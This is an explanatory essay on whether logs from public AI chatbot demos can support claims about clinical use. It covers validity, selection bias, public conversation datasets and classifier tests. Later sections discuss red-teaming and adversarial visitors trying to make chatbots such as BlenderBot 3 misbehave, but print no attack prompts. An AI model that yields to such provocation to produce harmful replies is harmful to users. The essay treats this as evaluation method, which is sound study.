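# Can logs from public AI demos support claims about clinical and regulated use?

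## What demo logs record and what a deployment claim says

Developers often put a trial version of an AI system on a website that anyone can use before they sell it. The server logs, called demo telemetry, contain visitors' messages, the system's responses, any ratings visitors gave, the times, and technical data such as the browser and model version. Developers use these logs to find bugs, and many also cite them as evidence that the system is safe or useful. Citing them this way is a serious matter when the buyer is a hospital or another regulated organization, because people there may act on the system's answers and come to harm.

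Suppose a company builds an assistant that answers patients' questions about their medicines. It runs a free demo for three months, and visitors hold 20,000 sessions. Nobody reports an injury, and staff find no dangerous answers in the transcripts they read. The company then writes to a clinic that the assistant is ready for its patients, citing 20,000 trouble-free sessions. The count is correct, and the conclusion may be too, but the company has given no reason to think that the clinic's patients, who are ill, would fare as well as the website's visitors.

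Companies make claims like this, sometimes with better evidence than a demo. Hippocratic AI, a US company whose voice agents talk to patients, says on its web page *Safest Clinical Voice AI for Healthcare* that, after over 775,000 test calls by clinicians, its newest model gives correct advice 99.90% of the time and harmful advice 0.00% of the time. Clinicians scored those calls, which nobody does for most demo sessions, but the callers were testers, not patients.

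### What a log contains and what it lacks

The log of one session in the medicines demo might consist of a time, a rough location, a model version, six messages and a thumbs-up. WildChat is a large public log of this kind. Researchers gathered its conversations by offering free access to ChatGPT.

Suppose a visitor types that they took their blood pressure pill twice this morning and asks what to do. A frightened patient could type this, but so could a pharmacist trying out the assistant before recommending it, a student or an employee of a rival firm. The log usually doesn't establish who the visitor was, why they came or whether the pill exists. It also stops when the visitor closes the window, so the company doesn't learn whether they phoned a doctor, ignored the answer or went to hospital.

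Collecting more sessions does not help with this, and there is a short proof. Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee (2026), in *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, let $o$ stand for everything that someone observed and $z$ for a fact that nobody did. Any account of how the two go together has the form

$$p(o, z) = p(o)\,q(z \mid o)$$

where $q$ can be anything at all unless some further assumption restricts it. Every choice of $q$ gives exactly the same distribution of observations, so the observations cannot pick out the right one. Their main example is an employer who reads a hidden trait such as diligence into a job applicant's record, but the algebra applies just as well to the identity of a demo visitor.

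Suppose physicians read all 20,000 transcripts and find 20 bad answers, a rate of 0.1%. If 2,000 of the sessions came from real patients, the rate among patients could be anything from zero (if none of the 20 went to a patient) to 1% (if all of them did). If 18,000 sessions came from patients, the top of the range drops to about 0.11%. The log is consistent with any of these rates, and only information from outside it, such as a question at sign-in, can narrow the range.

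"Trouble-free" could mean no thumbs-down, no hit from an automatic filter, or no bad answer in a sample that a physician read. *Evaluating Task-oriented Dialogue Systems* (Braggaar, Liebrecht and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 122 studies and found that researchers assessed a wide variety of qualities in a wide variety of ways, and did not always report clearly how they measured them. The review separates judging the replies themselves from judging the system in context, for instance by whether users got their task done. A demo log provides decent evidence about the replies but little about the system in context. Even for the replies, ratings miss some errors, because a visitor who never got a warning about alcohol won't complain if they don't know that one was due.

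### External validity

*Statistical Conclusion Validity and Internal Validity* (Shadish, Cook and Campbell, 2002) defines validity as the approximate truth of an inference and applies the term only to inferences, not to designs or methods. A demo log is therefore neither valid nor invalid. The same log can support the claim that the assistant sometimes confuses two drugs with similar names without supporting the claim that the assistant is safe for people over 75.

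Internal validity concerns whether one thing caused another in the data studied, for example whether bad answers fell because of a new prompt or because the visitors changed. Construct validity concerns whether a measurement represents what it is taken to represent, for example whether the absence of a thumbs-down means that an answer was safe. External validity concerns whether a finding holds for people, tasks, settings, times and outcomes other than those studied. Shadish and colleagues define external validity only for cause-and-effect relationships. Findley, Kikuta and Denly (2021), in *External Validity*, apply it to any inference from a sample. The wider sense is the useful one here because a failure rate is not a causal effect.

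The same flaw can affect either internal or external validity, depending on the claim. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) illustrates this with a token limit, a cap on how much text a system may process. Free demos often have such caps. A tight cap distorts a measurement of what the model can do in general, which is a problem of internal validity. If the claim is only about the model under that cap, the measurement is sound, and whether real users will have the same cap is a question of external validity.

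The target population of a deployment claim is the people and situations the claim is about. For a claim about a clinic, these can differ from the people and situations in a demo in several ways.

Shadish and colleagues note that people who join a study may differ systematically from those who do not, even within the target population. They may like volunteering, desperately need help, or have nothing else to do. Staff in an Arkansas work programme picked the most job-ready applicants, which can make a programme look more effective than it would be for everyone else. People who seek out a chatbot demo probably find chatbots easy to use.

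Demo visitors ask whatever comes to mind, while a clinic's patients ask about their own prescriptions, often several at once. Results can also depend on the setting. Shadish and colleagues cite a programme for drug abusers that worked in rural areas but failed in cities, perhaps because drugs are easier to get in cities. For the assistant, the comparable difference may be whether a nurse reads the conversation.

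An AI assistant can please its users without changing their health, just as a cancer treatment can do well on quality of life and badly on survival.

Drug guidance changes over time, and so do people's habits with chatbots. Munger (2019) argues in *Knowledge Decays* that findings about a fast-changing world go out of date quickly enough to be a large source of error, and treats "temporal validity" as a form of external validity. Findley and colleagues add that the target of any inference lies in the future.

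In experimental terms, the AI system is the treatment, and it may differ between the demo and the clinic. The clinic may get a newer model, different instructions and a connection to its own records. Shadish and colleagues mention drugs that work well alone but are deadly in combination, and software components can also interact badly.

A move from demo to clinic changes nearly everything at once, and the effects of these differences can interact. Findley and colleagues note that a result may hold when either the year or the outcome measure changes, but fail when both change together.

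A log's value as evidence also depends on whether it includes anyone from the target population. Findley and colleagues call it generalising when the sample comes from the target population and transporting, which is usually harder, when the target is a different population. An analyst can check how the assistant did with people over 75 only if some of them used the demo. Otherwise, claims about patients that age have to rest on other knowledge.

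The error that results is selection bias: whoever or whatever enters the data differs from the target in ways that affect the result. Findley and colleagues give a formula for it in terms of treatment effects, and the same reasoning works for a failure rate. If the log covers part of the target population and a share $w$ is missing from it, then

$$r_{\text{log}} - r_{\text{target}} = w\,(r_{\text{log}} - r_{\text{missing}})$$

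where each $r$ is a failure rate. Say the log covers 5% of the target, with a failure rate of 0.1%, while the rate in the missing 95% is 1.1%. The true rate is then 1.05%, more than ten times what the log shows. In the medicines case $w$ may well be 1, because none of the clinic's patients visited the demo, and then the bias is the entire difference between the two groups. The formula has a reassuring side as well. When the failure rate is the same in both groups the bias is zero, however odd the visitors were in other respects.

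### Writing a claim that someone can check

A claim such as "ready for the clinic's patients" is too vague to test. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends that each study specify the population, task, organisational context and AI implementation for which its findings should hold, and what evidence would extend them. A deployment claim needs the same details, plus an outcome, a time period and a tolerated level of error.

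| Part of the claim | In the company's letter | In a version that the clinic could check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Population | "patients" | Adults registered at the clinic who take at least one prescription medicine |
| Task | not stated | Questions about dose, timing and side effects |
| Setting | not stated | The clinic's online portal, in English and Spanish, with a nurse reading flagged conversations the same day |
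| System version | "the assistant" | Version 2.3, with the clinic's own instructions and drug list |
| Outcome | "trouble-free" | An answer that two physicians, reading separately, judge likely to harm a patient who follows it |
| Period | not stated | The first six months after launch |
| Tolerated error | not stated | Fewer than 1 such answer per 2,000 conversations, with 95% confidence |

Filling in the right-hand column requires decisions that the company could avoid in the letter. One is whether the physicians should count a harmful answer that the nurse caught in time. They should if the claim is about the assistant, but perhaps not if it is about the service as a whole, and the two counts could differ a lot. Setting the tolerated error also means choosing both the highest acceptable rate and how sure the clinic wants to be that the true rate is below it.

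Mukundan and colleagues propose a "Validity Case", a document in which an institution sets out each consequential claim with its evidence and limits. They want the evidence standard set before testing where feasible, and they reject any universal accuracy threshold because the right standard depends on how severe and reversible the errors are. They also want the evidence to match the intended use, since results that justify letting an AI assistant draft messages for a clinician to review do not show that it can safely advise patients on its own.

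Evaluators should describe the gaps in their data just as precisely. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a template for reporting AI evaluations, asks them to name the contexts, populations and deployment settings that their data represent poorly. For the medicines demo, they might write that the logs include no confirmed patients or sessions in Spanish and cover only version 2.1. The clinic would learn more from this than from the figure of 20,000.

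### Four kinds of claim

How much this matters depends on what the company wants to show. The easiest claim to support is that a failure can happen. Mukundan and colleagues describe a study in which physicians put 222 patient questions to four public chatbots and classed between 5% and 13% of the answers as unsafe, depending on the chatbot. This was red-teaming, an organised attempt to find a system's failures before others do. It shows that those chatbots could give harmful advice but, as Mukundan and colleagues note, does not estimate how often they do so in routine use.

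A claim that one version is better than another also requires that both versions had comparable visitors, ideally through random assignment, and that their ranking holds in the clinic. There is some reason to expect the ranking to hold, since Shadish and colleagues observe that across many collections of studies the direction of an effect tends to stay the same even when its size varies considerably. But a ranking can reverse when the mix of questions changes. Suppose the old version errs on 2% of all questions, while the new one errs on 1% of general questions and 4% of questions about doses. In a demo where a tenth of the questions concern doses, the new version looks better, with an error rate of 1.3% against 2%. In a clinic where half of them do, it is worse, at 2.5%. Shadish and colleagues also make an exception for outcomes such as death, where small differences in effect size can matter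 a great deal, so the direction alone may not be enough for a clinic.

To claim that a failure occurs at a given rate, the company needs the right denominator, and every row of the table applies. Hippocratic AI's 99.90% is such a claim. The task was narrow, at least in the earlier rounds. *Real-World Evaluation of Large Language Models in Healthcare (RWE-LLM)*, the company's 2025 preprint, covers 307,000 calls, across four iterations of the system, to a non-diagnostic agent for patient education, follow-ups and administrative support. The current figure of 775,000 calls looks like a running total, so the newest version probably accounts for fewer calls than the headline suggests. *Perfecting Human–AI Interaction at Clinical Scale* (2026), by the company's own researchers, also gives reasons to expect real calls to be harder than a clean test, listing imperfect audio, indirect intent and callers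 who switch language midway.

Hippocratic AI also has production traffic, meaning customers' use of the released product. Its *Built For Trust* says that more than 200 million live interactions confirm that performance in the field matches the simulated testing. This is the right comparison, but its strength depends on how many live calls clinicians graded on the same scale and how the company picked them.

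Rate claims can also bring legal trouble. In 2024 Pieces Technologies, which sells AI documentation tools to hospitals, settled with the Texas attorney general over its advertised error rates. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising*, the company had advertised a critical hallucination rate below 0.001% and a severe hallucination rate below 1 per 100,000. The two limits are equal. The attorney general's office alleged that the figures were likely inaccurate. Pieces denied wrongdoing and stood by its rate, according to Healthcare Dive. The attorney general announced that, under the settlement, the company agreed to disclose the extent of its products' accuracy and to make sure that hospital staff understand how far to rely on them. A hospital with only the advertised figure cannot tell whose findings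 of hallucinations count, what makes a hallucination severe, or how many summaries anyone read.

The hardest claim to support is that using the system improves or harms people's outcomes. It requires a comparison with what would have happened without the system, which conversation logs don't contain. Good answers in a log don't show that the system helped. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, found that people with a chatbot's help identified medical conditions less accurately than people using their usual resources.

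### Why a failure carries over more easily than a clean record

Suppose the demo log contains one conversation in which the assistant told a visitor to double a dose, even though doubling it would be dangerous, and a physician confirms the error. The error is relevant to the clinic if it will run the same version and some patient might ask something similar. The visitor's identity hardly matters, because the model gets the same question whether a student or a patient types those words.

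A failure appears in a demo log only if the risky situation comes up, the assistant gets it wrong, and someone notices. A log with no failures may mean that the assistant is reliable, that the situation was rare in the demo, or that nobody looked closely.

Say the risky situation is a dosing question from someone with kidney disease, and that the assistant gets it wrong one time in five. In the demo the question comes up once in 10,000 sessions, and people notice a tenth of the errors. The expected number of recorded failures in 20,000 sessions is

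$$20{,}000 \times \tfrac{1}{10{,}000} \times \tfrac{1}{5} \times \tfrac{1}{10} = 0.04$$

so the log will almost certainly be clean. At a clinic with many kidney patients the question might come up once in 50 conversations. Over 20,000 conversations the same assistant would then give about 80 wrong answers.

More demo sessions would eventually reveal this particular failure, but they would not reveal a failure whose trigger never occurs among demo visitors. Mukundan and colleagues make the related argument that past conversations alone are not enough to forecast future ones, because they cannot identify the process that produces them. What users type depends on their own choices, the model's replies, the interface and the surrounding workflow.

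A confirmed failure in a demo may not carry over to a clinic either. The developer may have fixed it in the version the clinic will use, or the clinic's nurse may catch it before a patient acts. The clinic can easily test the first possibility by running the same conversation on its own version several times, since the answers vary from run to run.

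## Finding out who used the demo and why

A clinic has to know who visited the demo to judge how much weight to give a clean record. Companies rarely publish their demo logs, but researchers have released three large collections of chatbot conversations and described how they gathered them. None of the three is medical, but they are useful here because much the same factors determine who ends up in any log of this kind, including the medicines company's.

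### Three public collections

The research institute Ai2 built WildChat by putting two chatbots, one running on GPT-3.5 Turbo and the other on GPT-4, on Hugging Face Spaces, a site where developers host demos. Visitors didn't need an account, but they had to let Ai2 collect their conversations. The first release covers about a year from April 2023, and a larger one, WildChat-4.8M, runs to July 2025. Ai2 warns that the service mainly attracts developers and other people connected to IT, and that anonymity may encourage conversations that people would avoid on a site that requires registration.

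Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *LMSYS-Chat-1M*, describe a million conversations from a free website that they ran from April to August 2023. Visitors could talk to one model, compare two of their choice, or compare two anonymous ones. To keep people coming back, the team made a game of the comparisons and regularly published a leaderboard. Visitors didn't have to register, and accepting the terms of use counted as consent. The logs cover 25 models and about 210,000 IP addresses, but nearly half of the conversations are with a single model, Vicuna-13B, from the family that the site offered by default. The team says most users were hobbyists and researchers who wanted to try the latest models. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems* (2026), which reanalyses the English conversations, describes them as evaluation sessions in which users probe and compare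 models.

Yan, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *SHARECHAT*, collected conversations that users of ChatGPT, Perplexity, Grok, Gemini and Claude had published at web links. They searched for the links in the Wayback Machine, an archive of web pages, and found 142,808 conversations, 72% of them from ChatGPT and less than 1% from Claude. The users weren't talking to a research project, so being observed by one can't have changed what they typed. But they chose which conversations to publish, and probably favoured ones they considered appropriate or valuable. Yan and colleagues regard neither ShareChat nor WildChat as the ground truth and recommend using the two together.

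### Who drops out on the way into a log

People who didn't browse Hugging Face had little chance of hearing about WildChat's chatbots. If the medicines company announces its demo on LinkedIn and a technology news site, the announcement will mostly reach people who work in technology or healthcare. Patients who don't hear about the demo are probably older and sicker than the people who visit it. Saving the link each visitor followed to the demo would at least show where they came from.

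Most people who hear about a demo have no reason to open it. Free access to GPT-4 appeals to people who already want to use it a lot, and a leaderboard appeals to people who enjoy comparing models. Patients who have just taken a double dose, or who trust their pharmacist, are more likely to phone a pharmacist than to try an unfamiliar website, and the very ill may not try anything new at all. The emergencies in the log may therefore be mostly hypothetical.

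A consent notice turns away people with sensitive questions or leads them to leave things out. Someone who takes medicine for HIV or schizophrenia may close the window, or may ask about "a tablet" without naming it. The second case is harder to spot because the log includes the person's question but not the name of the medicine. Anonymity has the opposite effect, as Ai2 points out, so a demo without accounts could also attract franker questions than a clinic's portal, where patients know that staff may read what they write.

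A log of sessions gives more weight to people who return than to people who gave up after one confusing answer. The imbalance can be large. Before comparing WildChat-4.8M with a Microsoft chatbot, Hicke and Tomlinson (2026) removed 3,099 IP addresses with very heavy use or an implausible spread of countries, states or languages. These were less than 0.2% of the addresses but accounted for about 21% of the conversations. Some were probably shared networks, but a few dozen enthusiasts would skew a demo's log in the same way. The company should report its results per visitor as well as per session.

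The publisher applies the last filter before releasing the logs. Zheng and colleagues tried to remove every conversation that contained personal information, which was sensible but would also remove one in which a patient pasted a hospital letter. Suh and Chang (2026) report in *Dataset Signatures in Human-LLM Interactions and User Modeling* that WildChat-4.8M contains only about 3.2 million conversations because Ai2 removed toxic ones before releasing it. When Suh and Chang themselves removed duplicates, boilerplate and texts that also appeared in other datasets, they lost 46% of the English conversations in LMSYS-Chat-1M. A company that deletes very short sessions, staff tests and sessions containing names should report how many it deleted at each step, as researchers do for patients excluded from clinical trials.

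The effects of these filters multiply. Take a town with equal numbers of people under 40 and over 75. Say the older group are half as likely to hear of the demo, half as likely to open it if they do, and half as likely to accept the notice. They also hold half as many sessions each, and their sessions are half as likely to survive the company's filtering. Then

$$\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^5 = \tfrac{1}{32}$$

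and the log has 32 sessions from the younger group for every one from the older, although no single step looked alarming.

The simplest way to find out who used a demo and why is to ask the visitors. Before the first message, the demo could show one optional question: "Are you asking about a medicine you take, asking for someone you care for, or trying out the assistant?" Some visitors will skip it and some will lie, but even a rough count of real patients would help.

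### WildChat compared with Bing Copilot

Hicke and Tomlinson had access to private logs from Bing Copilot, the chatbot in Microsoft's search engine, so they could check WildChat against a mainstream product. From the people who appeared to start using Copilot between April and September 2024, they sampled about 250 who used it on one day, 250 on two days, and so on up to 50 days or more, for a total of 11,905. Most people used the chatbot on only a few days, so sampling this way gave them enough heavy users to study. They also drew about 1,000 conversations a day at random to track the overall mix. An AI model, GPT-4o-mini, labelled each conversation by subject and by what the user wanted.

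Copilot users who were active on more days wrote longer sentences, held more conversations a day and used it for more professional and creative work. WildChat's users resembled these power users more than ordinary ones. Hicke and Tomlinson measured this with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero for identical distributions and grows as they become more different. For the mix of subjects, WildChat's divergence was 0.28 from Copilot's least active users and 0.19 from its most active. For the mix of purposes, the figures were 0.34 and 0.26.

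| Share of conversations about | Copilot users active 1–10 days | Copilot users active 26 days or more | WildChat users active 1–10 days |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Programming | 5.1% | 8.9% | 14.5% |
| Creative writing | 3.5% | 6.4% | 21.6% |
| Health and medicine | 6.5% | 8.0% | 4.7% |
| Travel | 3.2% | 1.2% | 0.6% |
| Shopping | 1.7% | 0.9% | 0.6% |

Even WildChat's least active users asked about programming more often than Copilot's most active users did. Hicke and Tomlinson think the Hugging Face site is the likely reason. The share of questions about health differs less between WildChat and Copilot than the shares for most other subjects, but similar shares don't mean that similar people asked the questions.

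Copilot is also an imperfect baseline because it was part of a search engine. At the start of the study, about 5% of its users' conversations were attempts to reach a website, such as typing "facebook". Some of the gap therefore reflects Copilot's peculiarities rather than WildChat's. The study covers only Copilot's English-language interface in 2024, so a clinic would learn more by comparing a demo's users with its own patients.

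Much of WildChat-4.8M is templated text rather than conversation. Hicke and Tomlinson called a conversation "templated" if at least 100 conversations shared its first 500 characters, and 39% of the dataset met this definition. The most common template, which appears 200,698 times, is an instruction to play a character in a group chat for a video game. Somebody seems to have connected the free service to their own software. Most of the templated traffic arrived in bursts after September 2024, so the main comparison leaves out everything from then on. Zheng and colleagues also found clusters of near-identical messages in LMSYS-Chat-1M and suspected that scripts had sent them. One such script could add thousands of trouble-free sessions to the medicines demo's logs without adding any visitors. Counting sessions that open with the same characters would reveal it.

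Individual habits hardly changed. Over a person's time with Copilot, the complexity of their messages rose by 6–10% and their rate of completed tasks by 0–2%, while the differences between light and heavy users were about ten times as large. These are averages, so individuals may have changed in opposite directions. The completion figures are also uncertain, because the two authors agreed only 62% of the time when they labelled 300 WildChat conversations by hand. Simple look-ups fell from 62% to 49% of all conversations in six months, mostly because the new users had different habits from the old ones.

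Because users' habits are stable, a demo's launch-week visitors may be a poor guide to those who visit in its third month. It is also risky to assume that patients will learn to write questions as clear and detailed as those from enthusiasts. If the assistant does well in the demo partly because visitors ask good questions, the clinic should expect worse results.

WildChat had no accounts, so Hicke and Tomlinson had to treat each hashed IP address as one user. Hashing turns an address into the same code each time, which lets researchers link conversations without seeing the address. But a person who switches from home wifi to a phone network gets a second code, and a family or an office may share one. WildChat's 1.8 million "users" could therefore be many more or fewer than 1.8 million people, and a daily visitor can look like many one-time visitors. This may partly explain why light and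 heavy users looked so alike in WildChat. Miscounting users doesn't affect the comparison between WildChat and Copilot as a whole. Copilot's logs identified users by logins and cookies, and the medicines demo could do the same.

### Testing whether demo and clinic messages can be told apart

Comparing subjects and activity levels reveals only the differences that someone thought to look for. Suh and Chang instead used a classifier, a program that learns to sort items into categories, that could pick up any difference between users' messages. They took 50,000 English conversations from each of seven datasets, including two releases of WildChat, LMSYS-Chat-1M, ShareChat, and a set in which crowdworkers talked to Anthropic's models. After they deleted tell-tale marks, such as the placeholders that replace names, the classifier identified the right dataset from the users' messages alone 53.3%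 of the time, compared with 14.3% for guessing. It recognised the crowdworkers most reliably, at 86%, which is a reason to doubt that paid testers can stand in for patients.

Differences in topic explain little of this. For three pairs of datasets, Suh and Chang picked subsets with the same mix of topics, tasks and follow-up questions and the same average length. Accuracy fell by only 3 to 6 points, to between 74.9% and 83.2%, where chance is 50%. They matched the overall share of each category but not every combination of categories, so some of the remaining difference may come from how topics and tasks are combined. Even if a company shows that its visitors asked about the same topics as patients, the two groups may still have asked in different ways.

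The company can run this test on its demo log and a small sample from the clinic. The sample could come from a supervised pilot or from questions that patients already send to staff, if the patients and the privacy rules allow it. A pilot is better because people write differently to a nurse than to a chatbot.

1. Take about 550 conversations from each source, in the same language. With only 400 training conversations per source, Suh and Chang's classifier could already tell three datasets apart with 65.3% accuracy, against 72.5% with 40,000.
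2. Keep only what the visitors and patients typed. Delete names, redaction marks, standard greetings and templated sessions. When Suh and Chang left the models' replies in, accuracy on the same three datasets jumped from 72.5% to 94.2%.
3. Set aside 150 conversations from each source for testing. Keep each person's conversations on the same side of the split, or the classifier can score well just by recognising someone's habitual wording.
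4. Run each conversation through an open language model (Suh and Chang used Qwen2.5-7B) and save the numbers that the model computes internally. Fit a logistic regression, a standard statistical method, to predict the source from those numbers.
5. Measure accuracy on the conversations set aside. Then repeat the whole procedure with two random samples of the demo log, which should give about 50%, and with two different months of it, to see how much visitors change anyway.

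With 300 test conversations, the result has a margin of error of about 6 percentage points either way.

An accuracy of $A$ has a direct interpretation when both sources contribute equally. Let $C$ be the set of conversations that the classifier attributes to the clinic. Then

$$P_{\text{clinic}}(C) - P_{\text{demo}}(C) = 2A - 1$$

where each $P$ is the share of that source's conversations that falls in $C$. At 75% accuracy, $C$ might make up 75% of the clinic's conversations and 25% of the demo's, a gap of 50 points.

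A high score therefore shows that the two groups write differently, but the difference may be harmless. Patients might say "meds" where enthusiasts say "medication", and the assistant might handle both equally well. Suh and Chang note that the test doesn't identify the cause of a difference or which dataset is representative. To find out whether the difference matters, the company can have physicians grade the assistant's answers in the conversations that the classifier most confidently attributes to the clinic and in the rest, then compare the error rates.

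There is some evidence that such differences can matter. Suh and Chang trained AI models to imitate the users in each dataset, then had these simulated users bring the same 100 school maths problems to the same assistant. The assistant solved 9.6% of the problems with simulated WildChat users and 26.8% with simulated ShareChat users. Since the problems were the same, the difference must have come from how the users presented them. The effect might be smaller with real people, because the experiment forced the simulated users to reveal each problem in short pieces.

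A low score is weaker evidence than it looks. Imagine that a tenth of the clinic's conversations come from patients with complicated conditions who never visited the demo, and that nobody could tell the other nine tenths from demo sessions. The best possible classifier would get

$$A = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(1 + 0.1) = 55\%$$

and a test with 300 conversations couldn't reliably distinguish that from guessing. The problem is worse for rare harms. The clinic tolerates fewer than 1 harmful answer per 2,000 conversations. A type of question that makes up 1 in 2,000 of the clinic's conversations, never occurs in the demo and always gets a harmful answer would use up that whole allowance. It would raise the best possible accuracy to 50.025%, and detecting so small an increase would take millions of conversations.

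The classifier also receives only text. A healthy student and a patient with failing kidneys can type the same question about ibuprofen, and an answer that is safe for the student may be dangerous for the patient.

### Profiling the questions

A classifier score doesn't show what is missing from the demo. To find that out, the company can tag each conversation with a fixed set of labels and count them. Rajkomar, Sudarshan and colleagues (2026) call the result a query profile in *The Validity Gap in Health AI Evaluation*. The team, all Apple employees, studied public benchmarks (fixed sets of test questions), but the method also works for demo logs. Their profile has 16 fields, which cover the question's topic, what the person wants to know, and context such as the person's age group and whether they include test results.

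They applied it to 18,707 consumer questions from six health benchmarks and compared the result with a US national survey of visits to doctors' offices. Managing a chronic disease was the purpose of 5.5% of the questions, while chronic conditions were the main reason for 39% of the visits. Preventive care made up 2.7% of the questions and 23% of the visits. Only new symptoms matched, at 24% of both. Laboratory results appeared in 5.2% of the questions, and text copied from a medical record in 0.6%. Self-harm and suicidal thoughts together made up less than 0.7%, and most of those questions came from forum posts rather than the benchmark of chatbot conversations.

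Visits are an imperfect comparison, as Rajkomar and colleagues acknowledge. A patient with stable diabetes may see a doctor four times a year about the diabetes and ask a chatbot only about a rash. People over 65 account for 4.6% of the questions, but they are counted only where the question contains some clue to the person's age. Nearly all the rest count as "adult" by default, so nobody knows how many came from older people. The study shows that the benchmarks provide hardly any evidence on whether AI systems do worse on the missing kinds of question.

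Rajkomar and colleagues did most of the tagging with an AI model, GPT-5.2, using written definitions for every label. A second model from another company agreed with it on 90% of the labels in one benchmark, and two physicians who reviewed 80 questions found 97% of the labels reasonable. Simple keyword rules did much worse. They marked all 1,750 questions in a fitness set as involving both obesity and respiratory disease, and the team had to discard those labels. The AI tagging tool is open source, so the medicines company could start from it and add fields for drug questions, such as the number of medicines mentioned.

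If the company tags its 20,000 demo sessions and the clinic's 550 conversations, part of such a profile might look like this, with invented figures.

| Feature of the conversation | Demo log | Clinic sample |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Asks about a medicine the person takes | 31% | 88% |
| Contains signs that the person is over 65 | 3% | 24% |
| Contains no clue to age | 86% | 55% |
| Mentions three or more medicines | 2% | 27% |
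| Mentions kidney disease | 0.1% | 4% |
| Is in Spanish | 0% | 18% |

The company should use the same tagger on both sources. If it took the clinic's ages from medical records and the demo's from clues in the text, the demo's users would look younger than they were, because few visitors mention their age. For the same reason, "no clue to age" should have its own row instead of being counted as "adult".

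Percentages don't show how much evidence there is, so the company should also report counts. Two percent of 20,000 is 400 sessions with three or more medicines, enough for physicians to learn something about how the assistant handles such cases. Giving those sessions more weight could partly correct for the shortage. Weighting can't help with Spanish, because the logs contain no Spanish sessions. The company would have to test the assistant in Spanish or limit its claim to English.

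Rare labels need checking by hand. If 20 demo sessions mention kidney disease and the tagger wrongly adds that label to 1% of the others, it will flag about 220 sessions, roughly 200 of which don't mention the disease. A clinician could check all 220 in a day or two.

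## Separating attacks and tests from ordinary use

A profile of the questions in a demo log doesn't show why visitors asked them. Most of the 400 sessions that mention three or more medicines may have come from patients, or from a few pharmacists who spent an afternoon inventing difficult cases.

Visitors to a demo come for at least four reasons. Curious people want to see what the assistant does, so they ask something easy or silly and leave. Testers look for mistakes, often with good intentions. Hostile users want the assistant to produce something offensive or dangerous, perhaps to embarrass the company. Both testers and hostile users engage in adversarial use, which is use intended to make the system fail or misbehave. People with a real need are asking about a medicine they have and may act on the answer. Only this last group resembles the clinic's patients, but visitors may move between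 groups, for example by starting with a joke and then asking about their own tablets.

The design of a site affects who uses it. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, contrast LMSYS-Chat-1M, whose users came to evaluate models, with WildChat, whose users brought everyday tasks. The LMSYS conversations are shorter and contain more edge cases and ill-defined tasks, while WildChat's contain more complex instructions. In their samples, about 2.5% of LMSYS replies were refusals, compared with fewer than 1% in WildChat. The two sites offered different models, so the users' purposes may not explain the whole gap. Still, a medicines demo that invites people to "catch the assistant out" will probably attract more testers than one inviting questions about their prescriptions.

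### Why red-teaming doesn't give a failure rate

Microsoft's AI red team had tested more than 100 products by October 2024. Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues write in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025) that when the team finds a prompt that leads to a harmful reply, it may still not know how likely that prompt, or a similar one, is to do so again. Repeating prompts helps the team estimate this. To check an image generator for gender bias, the team sent it each prompt 50 times and counted the results.

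Repetition can't show how often users will type the prompt. The failure rate in use is

$$r = \sum_x q(x)\,f(x)$$

where $q(x)$ is the share of users' messages that are $x$, and $f(x)$ is the probability that the assistant answers $x$ badly. A red team looks for messages with a high $f$ and learns nothing about $q$. In the earlier example of the dosing question from someone with kidney disease, $f$ was one in five in both the demo and the clinic, but $q$ was 200 times as high in the clinic.

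The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) ran a pilot in which some testers red-teamed chatbots, trying to make them break their rules, while others used the same chatbots realistically, for tasks such as planning a meal. In all three examples NIST published, the score for rule-breaking was higher under red-teaming. For a chatbot that had to discuss TV series without spoilers, it was 5.40 out of 10, against 3.26 in realistic use. Yet that chatbot's overall risk score was higher in realistic use, at 4.29 against 3.55, because the people using it rated it poorly. Their ratings all fall on whole steps of the scale, so they may come from a single questionnaire, and I put little weight on the reversal.

 

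OpenAI has made a related comparison, setting adversarially chosen prompts against ordinary past conversations as predictors of production behaviour.

### The BlenderBot 3 demo

On 5 August 2022 Meta opened a public demo of BlenderBot 3, a chatbot that could search the web and remember what a visitor had told it. Any adult in the United States could use it after accepting the terms. *BlenderBot 3* (Shuster, Xu and colleagues, 2022) describes how it worked. Visitors could give each reply a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down, and choose a reason if they disliked it. A safety classifier labelled both the visitor's message and the bot's draft reply as safe or unsafe, and the bot changed the subject if either was labelled unsafe. The bot also had prewritten messages for topics such as self-harm and covid, so the logs contain little evidence of how the model itself would have handled them.

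In its launch announcement, Meta (2022) wrote that people had flagged only 0.16% of the bot's replies as rude or inappropriate. That is about 15 of 9,197 replies, all to early visitors whom Meta had attracted with a small advertising campaign.

Xu, Ju and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*, analysed 227,637 conversations from the launch to 17 November 2022. They classed a conversation as adversarial if the safety classifier had flagged more than 5% of its messages, and as standard otherwise. This made 60,128 conversations (26%) adversarial. Crowdworkers then judged a sample of about 13,000 messages from visitors and the bot, deciding each by a majority of three. They found 0.59% of the bot's replies inappropriate in standard conversations and 2.4% in adversarial ones (one passage of the paper gives 2.2%). The overall rate was 1.1%,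 about seven times the figure in Meta's announcement.

Xu and colleagues report far fewer adversarial conversations during the advertising campaign than after the launch, when press coverage and social media brought visitors who wanted to discuss divisive politics, Facebook and Meta's chief executive. They also mention that players mostly behaved well in LIGHT, a role-playing game that awarded points for staying in character. The share of adversarial conversations therefore depends on publicity and design as well as on the model, so a company can't assume that the share will be the same in a clinic as in its demo.

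### What visitors' ratings missed

Most of the jump from 0.16% to 1.1% comes from counting visitors' flags in one case and crowdworkers' judgements in the other. A rise in hostility among visitors doesn't explain it, because visitors flagged about 0.10% of replies as inappropriate after the launch, which is less than before. Only 31% of users rated anything, and they rated fewer than 5% of the replies.

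Visitors also flagged replies as inappropriate at nearly the same rate in standard conversations (0.099%) and adversarial ones (0.104%), although crowdworkers found a fourfold difference between the two groups. Someone trying to get an offensive reply has little reason to flag it.

Xu and colleagues had crowdworkers judge samples of replies with each kind of rating.

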